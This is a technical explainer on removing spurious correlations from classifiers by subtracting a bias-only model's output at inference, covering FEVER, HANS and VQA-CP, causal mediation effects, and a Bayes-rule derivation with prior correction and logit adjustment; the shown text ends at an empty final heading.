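# Subtracting a bias-only model at inference to remove spurious correlations

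## What is a bias-only model, and what does it mean to subtract one?

Subtracting a bias-only model is a way to make a trained classifier's predictions depend less on accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, and it learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. Training strengthens its reliance on any pattern that predicts those labels, whether the pattern belongs to the task or exists only because of how someone put the examples together. The bias-only model is a second classifier that has access to little besides the accidental patterns. Its output estimates how much they influence the first classifier's answer, and the user subtracts that estimate when making a prediction, without retraining the first classifier.

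A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A *shortcut feature* is an input feature that predicts the label only through such a link. In this literature, "bias" usually just means a classifier's reliance on shortcut features.

Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because the test set usually comes from the same dataset as the training data. It has the same accidental patterns, so a classifier that relies on them scores well. Exposing the problem requires a *shifted test set*, in which those patterns no longer predict the label as they did in training.

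### Three known shortcuts

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset for automatic fact checking, made up of 185,445 short claims to be checked against Wikipedia. Annotators took facts from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO according to the evidence they found. In early trials, most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this.

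In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) counted how often phrases in claims appeared with each label. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labeled REFUTES, as were 90% of those containing "yet to", although only about a fifth of all training claims have that label. They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone, without the evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and came within about eight points of the leading system that did use the evidence.

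Some of that could be real knowledge, since BERT's pretraining text includes Wikipedia. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with pretrained word representations and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage seems to come from the wording.

Their shifted test set, FEVER Symmetric, removes the cue. For each chosen pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second claim and evidence passage so that each claim is true according to one passage and false according to the other. Every phrase in a claim therefore occurs equally often with SUPPORTS and with REFUTES, and a claim-only classifier can do no better than chance. Given both claim and evidence, BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with those two labels and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

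Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), has a different shortcut. In MNLI, a large training set for the task, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though both sentences use the same words.

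McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, around such cases. In every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but it entails the hypothesis in only half of them. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When the premise did not, BERT's accuracy was 16% for hypotheses that merely reuse the premise's words, 4% for those that copy an unbroken run of them, and 16% for those that copy a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. Guessing would give 50%. BERT got none right when the only change was to swap subject and object, as with the doctors and the lawyer.

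In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, and the shortcut is in the question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that in VQA v1, the first large dataset of this kind, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". A program that answers "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, scores 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture and mostly asked about things that were in it. Over the whole dataset, a question-only model scored 48.21% and the best model that also used the picture scored 60.36%, so using the picture added about twelve points.

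In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-split the same data to create VQA-CP, in which the answers are distributed differently in training and test. They grouped the questions by their opening words and correct answer, and put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. For sport questions, the most frequent answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kind of picture stays the same, and only the link between question and answer changes. From the original split to the first version of VQA-CP, a question-only model's accuracy fell from 48.23% to 20.16%. The accuracy of the best model that used the picture fell almost as much, from 60.97% to 34.39%.

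### The two models and the subtraction

The claim-only classifier for FEVER and the question-only model for VQA began as diagnostic tools. Inference-time subtraction uses them to correct predictions. The *full model* takes the whole input: claim and evidence, premise and hypothesis, or picture and question. The *bias-only model* takes only the shortcut features, or only the part of the input that carries them.

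Two common ways to build a bias-only model are to withhold part of the input, as with the claim-only classifier, and to use only a few suspicious, hand-designed features. For language inference, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) fits a logistic regression to three features: the fraction of overlapping words, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and whether it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

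Hand-made features cover only the shortcuts that somebody has already noticed. Withholding part of the input has the opposite weakness, because the model learns every pattern in the rest that helps it predict the answer, including patterns worth keeping. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, give the example of a question about the colour of bananas. The words "what color" rightly narrow the answer to colours, but the word "bananas" pushes it towards yellow even when the bananas in the picture are green. A question-only model learns both effects, and its output doesn't separate the useful one from the harmful one.

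Both models express their answers in numbers. For each class a classifier first computes a *logit*, an unnormalised score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all classes k.

Logits of 2 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If a model scores each label separately as yes or no, the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts each logit z into a probability.

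In its simplest form the procedure is then:

1. Train the full model on the training data in the usual way.
2. Train the bias-only model on the same examples and the same labels, but give it only the shortcut features or the part of the input that carries them.
3. At test time run both models on the new input, subtract a multiple of the bias-only output from the full model's output, and choose the class with the highest result.

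Written out, with F(y) for the full model's output for class y and B(y) for the bias-only model's, the score in step 3 is

S(y) = F(y) − α · B(y).

The number α is the *subtraction strength*. When α is zero, the prediction is the full model's own. As α grows, a label predicted from the shortcut alone needs more support from the rest of the input. Published methods use either logits or probabilities for F and B, and the choice affects the result.

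The usual justification for step 3 relies on potential outcomes, a concept from causal inference. A potential outcome is the value an outcome would take if a variable were set to a given value. On this reading, B is the answer the system would have given if it had received only the shortcut, and subtracting it leaves what the rest of the input contributed.

### A worked example

In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the procedure to FEVER with two separately trained BERT models. They drop the NOT ENOUGH INFO label and subtract probabilities at a strength of 1. One example is the claim that, as of 2014, the electric chair was an optional method of execution in Alabama, Florida, South Carolina and Idaho. The evidence is a nearly identical sentence with Virginia in place of Idaho, so the correct label is REFUTES.

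| | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (claim and evidence) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Bias-only model (claim alone) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Difference after softmax | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The full model gets this wrong by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues trace the error mainly to the word "is", which is strongly correlated with SUPPORTS in the training data. The claim-only model favors SUPPORTS even more strongly. After the subtraction, REFUTES has the higher score, which is the correct answer.

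With two labels and a strength of 1, the answer is SUPPORTS if the full model gives that label a higher probability than the claim-only model does, and REFUTES if it gives a lower one. The same rule holds if one subtracts logits. The full model gave SUPPORTS a probability of 89%, but the claim-only model gave it 98% from the wording of the claim alone. The evidence made the claim look less likely, so the answer after subtraction is REFUTES.

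The same rule can just as easily introduce an error. If the evidence had named Idaho and the full model had given SUPPORTS a probability of 0.97, the subtraction would still return REFUTES, now wrongly, because of a gap of one percentage point between two separately trained networks. A lower subtraction strength α guards against this but can leave real errors uncorrected. At α = 0.5, the scores in the real example are 0.40 for SUPPORTS and 0.10 for REFUTES, so the original error remains. The answer changes only once α passes about 0.81, or about 0.54 with logits in place of probabilities.

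The last row shows little more than which label scored higher. The 0.54 is also not a probability that the claim is false, because the softmax is applied to differences between probabilities. Those differences always lie between −1 and 1, so with two labels the softmax can never go below 0.12 or above 0.88, however extreme the two models' probabilities are.

The example also doesn't show how often such reversals are right. Xu and colleagues chose it from cases where their method succeeded and rival methods failed, in a test set made up only of claims that a claim-only model gets wrong.

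### A short history

Before anyone subtracted bias-only models at test time, they were used mostly for *training-time debiasing*, which changes the loss, the example weights or the data so that the full model learns less of the shortcut. In visual question answering, for example, some earlier methods trained a question-only branch together with the full model and discarded the branch before testing. Niu and colleagues objected that this throws away the useful part of what the branch has learned. Their 2020 method keeps the branch at test time and subtracts the question's direct effect on the answer. Related counterfactual work from the same period dealt with scene graphs, which map the objects in a picture and the relations between them.

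In 2021 the approach spread to recommendation and to text. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues cite two recommendation papers from that year, one meant to counter the advantage of already popular items and the other to counter clickbait. They also cite a text classification method that has no separate bias-only model and instead compares the output for a text with the output for a copy in which some or all of the words are masked. Their own paper followed in 2022 and covered language inference, fact checking and paraphrase detection. They stressed the practical advantage that the subtraction works on an existing model, even one that a third party hosts. Xu and colleagues published their fact-checking method in 2023. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied the idea to large multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together, and to reward models, which score a language model's answers so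 that further training can favour the better ones.

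## Do potential outcomes justify the subtraction?

Xu and colleagues say the potential outcomes model inspired them to subtract the claim-only output. Statisticians use that model to reason about drug trials and social programmes, and it precisely defines phrases such as "the direct effect of the claim". It justifies the subtraction only if the two classifiers compute the quantities it defines and the subtraction leaves the quantity a fact checker wants.

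### Potential outcomes

*The Neyman-Rubin Model of Causal Inference and Estimation via Matching Methods* (Sekhon, 2007) describes the basic account, in which each unit, such as a patient, has two potential outcomes: Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀. We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so Sekhon calls causal inference a missing data problem. Random assignment still lets us estimate the average effect, because the treated and untreated groups then come from the same population.

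The potential outcomes account has conditions that also matter for classifiers. Sekhon insists on a clear treatment that somebody could in principle manipulate. He also points out that the model assumes a single version of each treatment. If "no treatment" could mean several things, Y₀ has several possible values, and so does the effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

A treatment can work by more than one route. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease and also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a *mediator*, a variable that carries part of the drug's effect.

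To separate the routes, let Y(x, m) be the outcome under treatment x and mediator value m, and let M(x) be the mediator's value under treatment x. Let x* be the reference treatment value, here no drug. The crucial term is Y(x, M(x*)), the outcome when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) uses this term to define the "pure direct effect", which Pearl calls the natural direct effect.

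The table lists the five standard effects and their values when Y = x + m + xm, M = x, and x goes from 0 to 1. In that example, Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 3.

| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 3 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | 2 |
| Total direct effect | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) | 2 |
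| Natural indirect effect | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 1 |

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect, 1 + 2 = 3. They do so for any function Y, because the term Y(x, M(x*)) enters one with a plus and the other with a minus. The total direct and natural indirect effects add up for a similar reason. But the natural direct and natural indirect effects come to only 2. The missing 1 is the product xm, which contributes only when treatment and mediator are both present. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives VanderWeele's general formula for this interaction:

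Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*)), here 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The total indirect effect includes the interaction, while the natural indirect effect leaves it out. Sometimes the interaction accounts for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. The drug and the proteins are useless without each other, so the natural direct and natural indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works. The total indirect effect then equals the total effect.

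Pearl's 2001 paper states the general rule in another form, in which the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. In the example, that reverse effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) = −2, so the total effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. The total indirect effect is the reverse effect with its sign changed. In a linear model, the reverse effect is the negative of the forward one, so the natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total effect. Some authors use these names differently. Kuroki (2016), in *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables*, uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity listed in the table as the total indirect effect, so his two effects always add up to the total effect.

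Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues seem to have mixed up the two sums. In their limitations section, they cite Pearl for the statement that the decomposition of the total effect "is only guaranteed in linear models", and add that deep learning models are not linear. That warning applies to the sum of the natural direct and natural indirect effects. Their method uses the sum of the natural direct and total indirect effects, which equals the total effect in nonlinear models too, so it does not have this limitation, though it has others. As reassurance, they cite Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), whose *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* reports that direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total in the language model GPT-2. This finding also concerns the sum that their method does not use.

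### From a drug trial to a classifier

In the causal view of a classifier, the shortcut is the treatment, the score for a class is the outcome, and the combined representation of the whole input is the mediator. Xu and colleagues draw one path from the claim directly to the output and another through the combination of claim and evidence. They draw no direct arrow from the evidence because, they reason, it contains no obvious bias. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use a similar graph, in which a feature such as word overlap affects the prediction both directly and through the text.

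The argument for subtracting is that the full model's output contains the effect of the shortcut by both routes, while the bias-only model's output contains only the direct effect, which is the bias. Subtracting the bias-only output therefore leaves the total indirect effect, which is what the claim contributes once the model has read it together with the evidence.

Xu and colleagues call the full model's raw output the "Total Causal Effect". Strictly, an effect is the difference between an output and the output under the reference value. Leaving out the reference output doesn't change the result when the subtraction strength is 1, because it would be subtracted from both terms and cancel.

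Other strengths are harder to square with the definitions. Subtracting α times the natural direct effect from the total effect leaves

total indirect effect + (1 − α) · natural direct effect,

so at α = 0.5 half of the supposed bias is still in the score. If the direct effect is bias, α should be 1. Yet Xu and colleagues treat the strength as a setting to choose, and Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues fit theirs on validation data. There may be good practical reasons for doing so, but the causal argument doesn't supply them.

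### Effects on an output, not on the world

In a drug trial the outcome is whether the patient recovers, but here it is a number that a program computes. Someone could measure a claim's direct effect on that number perfectly and still not know whether the claim is true.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues argue for the direct arrow by noting that a model with only the biased features predicts the label far better than chance. They infer that any change in those features affects the prediction. But the model's accuracy shows only that the features and labels are correlated in the dataset. It doesn't show that changing a feature would change the full model's output, let alone that it would do so by a route that bypasses the text. The full model, BERT, receives only the text, so word overlap can affect its output only through the text, and there is no direct arrow until somebody attaches a second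 model.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) uses a quite different graph, one that includes the true label. It studies cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes changes in a scan. It distinguishes several sources of bias. For example, age can influence both the disease and the scan, and hospital admission can create a link between a disease and an unrelated risk factor because only admitted patients enter the data. In *DISCO*, a predictor is stable if its predictions are independent of the bias features among cases with the same true label. One can test this independence on labelled data, but subtracting a bias-only output doesn't ensure it.

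Kavak and colleagues also point out that a predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies the criterion, and that the data must contain some exceptions to the shortcut, such as a few waterbirds photographed on land. If the species always determined the background, no method could separate the two from the data alone. The graphs behind the subtraction omit this requirement because they show where a score comes from, not how often the shortcut and the true label disagree.

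### What counts as "no input"

For a drug, the reference value is not taking it. But a neural network cannot process a missing input, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, so when they treat the picture or the question as absent, they replace the output of the corresponding branch with a constant that is the same for every answer. They reason that a person with no idea of the question would guess at random.

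They compared this uniform reference with two others on VQA-CP v2. One followed the answer frequencies in the training set, and the other used a separate, unconstrained learned constant for each answer. When they combined the branches by adding their scores, accuracy was 55.05% with the uniform reference, 38.06% with the training frequencies and 27.52% with the unconstrained constants. The uncorrected basic model scored 38.46%.

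The causal graph is the same in all three cases, yet one definition of "absent" raises accuracy by more than 16 points, another does nothing, and the third makes the model much worse. The training frequencies are also a reasonable choice, since a doctor who has seen no test results still knows that some diseases are more common than others. The uniform reference's performance is a good reason to prefer it in this setting, but the causal definitions don't determine which reference to use. Sekhon's single-version condition is meant to prevent this problem. Even a uniform reference requires choosing a constant, whose size affects how sharply the estimated bias favours one answer over another. Niu and colleagues show that an extremely large or small constant leaves the bias in place.

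The scale of the outcome is another open choice. Suppose a class starts with a logit of 0, the shortcut adds 2 and the rest of the input adds 2. On the logit scale the two don't interact, so the rest of the input contributes 2 with or without the shortcut. With two classes, the probabilities are 0.50 with neither contribution, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both. The rest of the input now contributes 0.38 without the shortcut (the natural indirect effect) but only 0.10 with it (the total indirect effect). Subtracting probabilities therefore gives the rest of the input much less credit when it agrees with a strong shortcut. Both calculations follow the definitions of these effects, which don't specify a scale.

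### A second model is not a blocked path

The natural direct effect compares two outputs of the same function Y. Computing it requires running the full system with the shortcut present and the mediator held at its reference value. A separately trained claim-only classifier is a different function with its own weights. Xu and colleagues write that this classifier simulates the absence of the fused information, but the argument for the simple version of the method is weakest at this step.

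If a full model has learned to ignore the wording of claims and predict from the evidence, the direct effect of "did not" on its output is zero. In the FEVER training data, 83% of claims with that phrase have the label REFUTES. A claim-only model trained on the same data that has learned just this frequency favours REFUTES over the other labels by about 1.6 on the logit scale, the logarithm of 0.83/0.17. Subtracting its output would push the unbiased full model away from REFUTES whenever a claim contains "did not". A full model that relies far too heavily on the phrase would get exactly the same correction, because the claim-only model's output does not depend on how the full model uses the phrase.

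The bias-only model estimates how well the shortcut predicts the label in the dataset, which is different from how much the full model uses the shortcut. The two may well be close when both networks learn from the same biased data, so the subtraction could remove roughly the right amount. But this is an empirical assumption, and calling the output a direct effect doesn't make it true. Bayes' rule offers a different justification that needs no blocked path, though it requires accurate probabilities from both models.

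Researchers still equate a bias-only model's predictive ability with the natural direct effect. *CausalDisenSeg* (2026), a method for outlining brain tumours in scans when some types of scan are missing, trains a small predictor on the features that it classes as bias. The paper argues that if the natural direct effect is not zero, this predictor's output will correlate with the correct answer. The method tries to suppress that predictive ability during training instead of subtracting at inference, but the same problem arises. A correlation would show that the features contain information about the tumour, but not that the main predictor uses them as a shortcut.

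The objection has less force when the bias-only model is a branch of one larger network, as in Niu and colleagues' method. One can then hold the other branches at a constant reference value and run the rest, so the direct effect is a real property of that network, given that value. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues get a similar result with existing models by merging the two outputs through a fixed formula and analysing the merged system. The direct effect is then exact, but it belongs to the merged system and depends on a direct path that they added, which is absent from BERT, the model whose mistakes they wanted to correct.

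### Is the direct path all bias?

Even if the direct effect has been measured correctly, the mathematics of mediation does not determine whether it is unwanted. Someone has to decide that. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) is unusually careful to state this assumption as a condition. If we treat the direct effect as bias, then the total indirect effect measures the unbiased effect.

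In Pearl's examples, the direct effect is sometimes the one to remove and sometimes the one to keep. In a discrimination case, the court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision had the applicant been of another sex and everything else been the same. The direct effect of sex on hiring is the wrong to be eliminated, and the effect through qualifications is not at issue. In another example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Here researchers want to keep the direct effect because it is a stable biological fact, whereas the indirect effect varies with marital status and whatever else affects the chance of pregnancy. Kavak and colleagues likewise treat mediators as shortcuts by default but allow exceptions, since some mediators carry useful information.

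Methods for text usually discard the direct path and keep the mediated one. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024), on detecting toxic language, removes the direct effect of words associated with toxicity in the training data and keeps their effect through the surrounding context. This makes sense for words that are offensive only in some contexts, but it is harder to defend for a word that is an insult nearly everywhere, because the word alone is then good evidence of toxicity.

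Niu and colleagues have the same problem with questions, where "what color" usefully narrows the answer but "bananas" misleads. They prefer the total indirect effect to the natural indirect effect because it compares two outputs that both include the question, which is supposed to preserve the useful context. As the example with x and m shows, the two effects differ only by the interaction. If the scores from the question and the fused reading add up, there is no interaction, so the two effects are identical and the subtraction removes the question's entire direct contribution, both helpful and harmful. Any context that survives must come from the fused reading or from a non-linear way of combining the branches.

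The mediated path, which the method keeps, can also carry the shortcut. A network that reads claim and evidence together can still learn that "did not" means REFUTES. Measurements by Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues suggest that this kind of problem occurs. On HANS, they computed how far the text, as mediator, shifts the odds towards entailment (the ratio of the entailment probability to that of the other class). For pairs where the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise but does not follow from it, the odds should not have risen, but they rose by 23% on average with the ordinary BERT model.

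They call this quantity the average total indirect effect and write that a good debiasing method should lower it. But in the same paper they also use the total indirect effect as the debiased prediction, so it represents both what remains after the bias is removed and the bias that still gets through. Both uses are legitimate, but only because the indirect path carries both good and bad information. The direct path does too, so sorting information by path doesn't sort it into good and bad.

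### The case for the causal reading

Some objections to natural effects in medicine lose their force with neural networks. Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a randomised crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) discusses a trial of smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks. Without further assumptions, no randomised experiment on these three variables corresponds to the pure direct effect of smoking, and strict critics conclude that claims about this effect can't be tested and are therefore unscientific.

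With a neural network, we can compute both potential outcomes for the same sentence. Vig and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph in which every function is known, so they can compute its output under any intervention. GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it took for "man". To find the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

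This answers the missing-data objection well and suggests how to measure a shortcut's direct effect convincingly. Vig and colleagues intervene within a single trained network, whereas the subtraction uses two separately trained classifiers and involves no such intervention. They also compare two actual words, so they don't have to invent an output for an absent input. A researcher could similarly replace "did not" in a claim with other wording, but the replacement would have to preserve the correct label, which is not easy with a negation.

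For the cases in between, Robins and Richardson offer a useful approach. They show that a direct effect with no matching experiment can gain one if the researcher adds variables to the graph that split the treatment into parts one could set separately. They argue that trying to name those parts helps researchers find practical interventions and notice when an intervention is "quite a stretch". The split is easy for a network with a question branch and a fused branch, because one can give the question to one branch and withhold it from the other. For BERT alone, which takes claim and evidence as one sequence of words, there is no obvious way to split the claim's influence into a part that goes straight to the answer and a part that is first combined with the evidence.

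The causal vocabulary also requires researchers to specify what they are removing. "Reducing language bias" could mean subtracting the natural direct effect, which keeps the interaction, or the total direct effect, which removes it. Once the definitions make this choice explicit, critics can object to it, or to the reference value, without having to guess what the method does.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also propose a causal description that fits the plain two-model subtraction exactly. The treatment is the choice of model, and the effect is the change in prediction when a deep learning model replaces the bias-only one. Both outputs are observable, neither needs a reference value, and neither network has to be treated as part of the other. At a subtraction strength of 1, the difference between the outputs is a total effect by definition. But the same is true of any two models, even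 ones that learned unrelated tasks, so the definition gives no reason to expect the class with the largest difference to be correct.

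## When does subtraction give the correct probabilities?

Bayes' rule justifies subtraction without mediators or reference values when the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent among examples with the same label. Subtracting the bias-only model's log-probabilities from the full model's, then adjusting for how common each label is, gives each label's probability given the rest of the input.

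### The derivation

Call the shortcut b, the rest of the input m and the label y. A well-trained full model estimates p(y | b, m), the probability of the label given both parts, and the bias-only model estimates p(y | b). The target is p(y | m), but we can rarely train a model to estimate it directly because removing the shortcut from the input is usually impossible, as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) point out in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*.

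The independence assumption is p(m | y, b) = p(m | y). In fact checking, it would mean that false claims containing "did not" come with the same kinds of evidence as other false claims, and likewise for true claims. The proof, a version of the one that Clark and colleagues give, has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule with b held fixed, p(y | b, m) = p(m | y, b) · p(y | b) / p(m | b).
2. By independence, p(m | y) can replace p(m | y, b).
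3. By Bayes' rule again, p(m | y) = p(y | m) · p(m) / p(y).
4. Substituting gives p(y | b, m) = [p(y | m) · p(y | b) / p(y)] · [p(m) / p(m | b)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

log p(y | m) = log p(y | b, m) − log p(y | b) + log p(y) + constant.

The constant is log p(m | b) − log p(m). It varies from input to input but is the same for every label, so it can't change which label scores highest. A softmax classifier's logits also differ from its log-probabilities only by an amount that is the same for every label, so subtracting logits gives the same ranking of labels as subtracting log-probabilities.

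Suppose that 20% of the claims in a dataset are false, but 80% of those containing "did not" are false. The odds that a claim is false are then 1 to 4 in general and 4 to 1 given the phrase. Suppose also that the evidence for one claim with the phrase is three times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. An accurate full model combines the phrase and the evidence to give odds of 4 to 3, a 57% probability that the claim is false. Subtracting the bias-only log-probabilities divides these odds by 4, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. Adding log p(y) then multiplies them by 1/4, which gives 1 to 12, or 8%. This is the correct probability based on the evidence without the phrase.

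### The prior term

Most subtraction methods leave out log p(y), the *prior* term, which represents how common each label is regardless of the input. Clark and colleagues give different reasons for leaving it out on different datasets. In MNLI the three labels are equally common, so the term is the same for all of them. In visual question answering they want to remove the influence of answer frequencies anyway. In question answering over text, their models pick out words in a passage, and a bias-only model of that kind can't easily learn a prior.

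*General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) absorbs p(y) into a "constant" in its main text, but keeps it in the appendix and notes that it affects the result. This term is constant across labels only if the labels are equally common. In the example above, suppose instead that the evidence is twice as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. The corrected probability that the claim is false is 67% without p(y) and 33% with it, so the predicted label changes from false to true. Which prediction is better depends on the data the classifier will face.

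### The best predictor for which test set?

Statisticians have long had to adapt classifiers to data in which the labels occur at different rates than in the training data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. If people with the disease look the same in the study as elsewhere, and so do people without it, the correction is to multiply each probability by the label's new frequency, divide by its old one, and rescale so the results add up to 1. If the classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of disease, but only 1% of the wider population has it, the corrected probability is about 8%.

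The same correction works separately within each group of inputs that share a shortcut. Let q(y | b) be the frequency of label y in the test data among inputs with shortcut b. The best prediction for the test data is then proportional to

p(y | b, m) · q(y | b) / p(y | b).

This requires only that p(m | y, b) stay the same between training and test. The shortcut and the rest of the input don't have to be independent. The table shows what this implies for different test sets.

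| Test data | Best score for label y |
|---|---|
| The shortcut predicts the label as in training | log p(y \| b, m) |
| The shortcut is unrelated to the label, and label frequencies are as in training | log p(y \| b, m) − log p(y \| b) + log p(y) |
| All labels are equally likely, whatever the shortcut | log p(y \| b, m) − log p(y \| b) |
| The shortcut predicts the label in a new way | log p(y \| b, m) − log p(y \| b) + log q(y \| b) |

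The third row is plain subtraction. FEVER Symmetric fits this row well because each claim occurs once as true and once as false, although the dataset's newly written evidence may differ from the training data in other ways. The second row corresponds to what *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, 2021) calls a nuisance-randomized distribution, in which the label is independent of the nuisance (here, the shortcut). In the first row, the full model is already the best predictor, so subtracting can only lower expected accuracy.

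Fact checking needs the version that doesn't assume independence. In this task, b is the whole claim and m is the evidence, so p(y | m) is the probability that an unseen claim is false given only the evidence, which is useless for checking the claim. The claim and evidence also aren't independent, since both are about the same subject. Prior correction gives a more sensible reading, in which the classifier still uses the claim to interpret the evidence but starts from even odds.

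VQA-CP is closer to the last row. For sport questions, plain subtraction removes the preference for "tennis" learned in training, but the best predictor for that test would also raise the probability of "skiing". A method meant for unknown data can't rely on knowing which answers are more common in the test set.

With enough unlabelled test data, one can estimate the new label frequencies. Saerens and colleagues start from the training frequencies, correct the classifier's outputs, average the corrected outputs to get new frequencies, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. They trained a network on two equally common classes and tested it on artificial data in which one class made up 10%. The procedure estimated that class's frequency at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they used the true frequencies. When the classes were still equally common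 in the test data, accuracy went from 87.0% to 86.9%. In principle, one could run the procedure separately for each shortcut, given enough test inputs that share it.

### Logit adjustment and pointwise mutual information

If the bias-only model receives no input, its best prediction is the label frequencies. Subtracting their logarithms from the full model's logits is called *logit adjustment*. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) use it in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* for datasets with a few very common labels and many rare ones. They show that, with accurate probabilities, it minimises the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates for each label. A classifier that always picks the most common label can have a low ordinary error but has a high balanced error.

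Menon and colleagues also show why the correction should be a subtraction. Some earlier methods divide each logit by a power of the label's frequency. When a rare label has a negative logit and another label has a positive one, subtracting the log of each label's frequency can give the rare label the highest score, but no such division can.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) apply a version of the same calculation to language models in *Surface Form Competition*. Their models answer multiple-choice questions by scoring the text of each option. A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" gets a low probability even when it is the only sensible option listed, partly because "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, takes up much of the probability. They therefore take each option's log-probability after the full question and subtract its log-probability after a short generic prompt. For "The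 bar closed because", for example, the generic prompt is just "because".

The difference estimates the *pointwise mutual information* between question and answer, which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. In the notation used here, log p(y | b, m) − log p(y | b) is the pointwise mutual information between y and m given b. It measures how strongly the rest of the input supports a label, and without the prior term it does not account for how common the label is.

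With the largest GPT-3 model, subtraction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions in OpenBookQA but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on those in the easier part of ARC. The options' scores after the generic prompt alone may help explain the difference. On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest generic score was correct only 10.6% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so subtracting these scores removed a misleading preference. On the ARC questions, it was correct 36.2% of the time, so subtraction removed useful information. But on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options, subtraction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% even though the option with the highest generic score was correct 56.0% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

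### Probabilities or log-probabilities?

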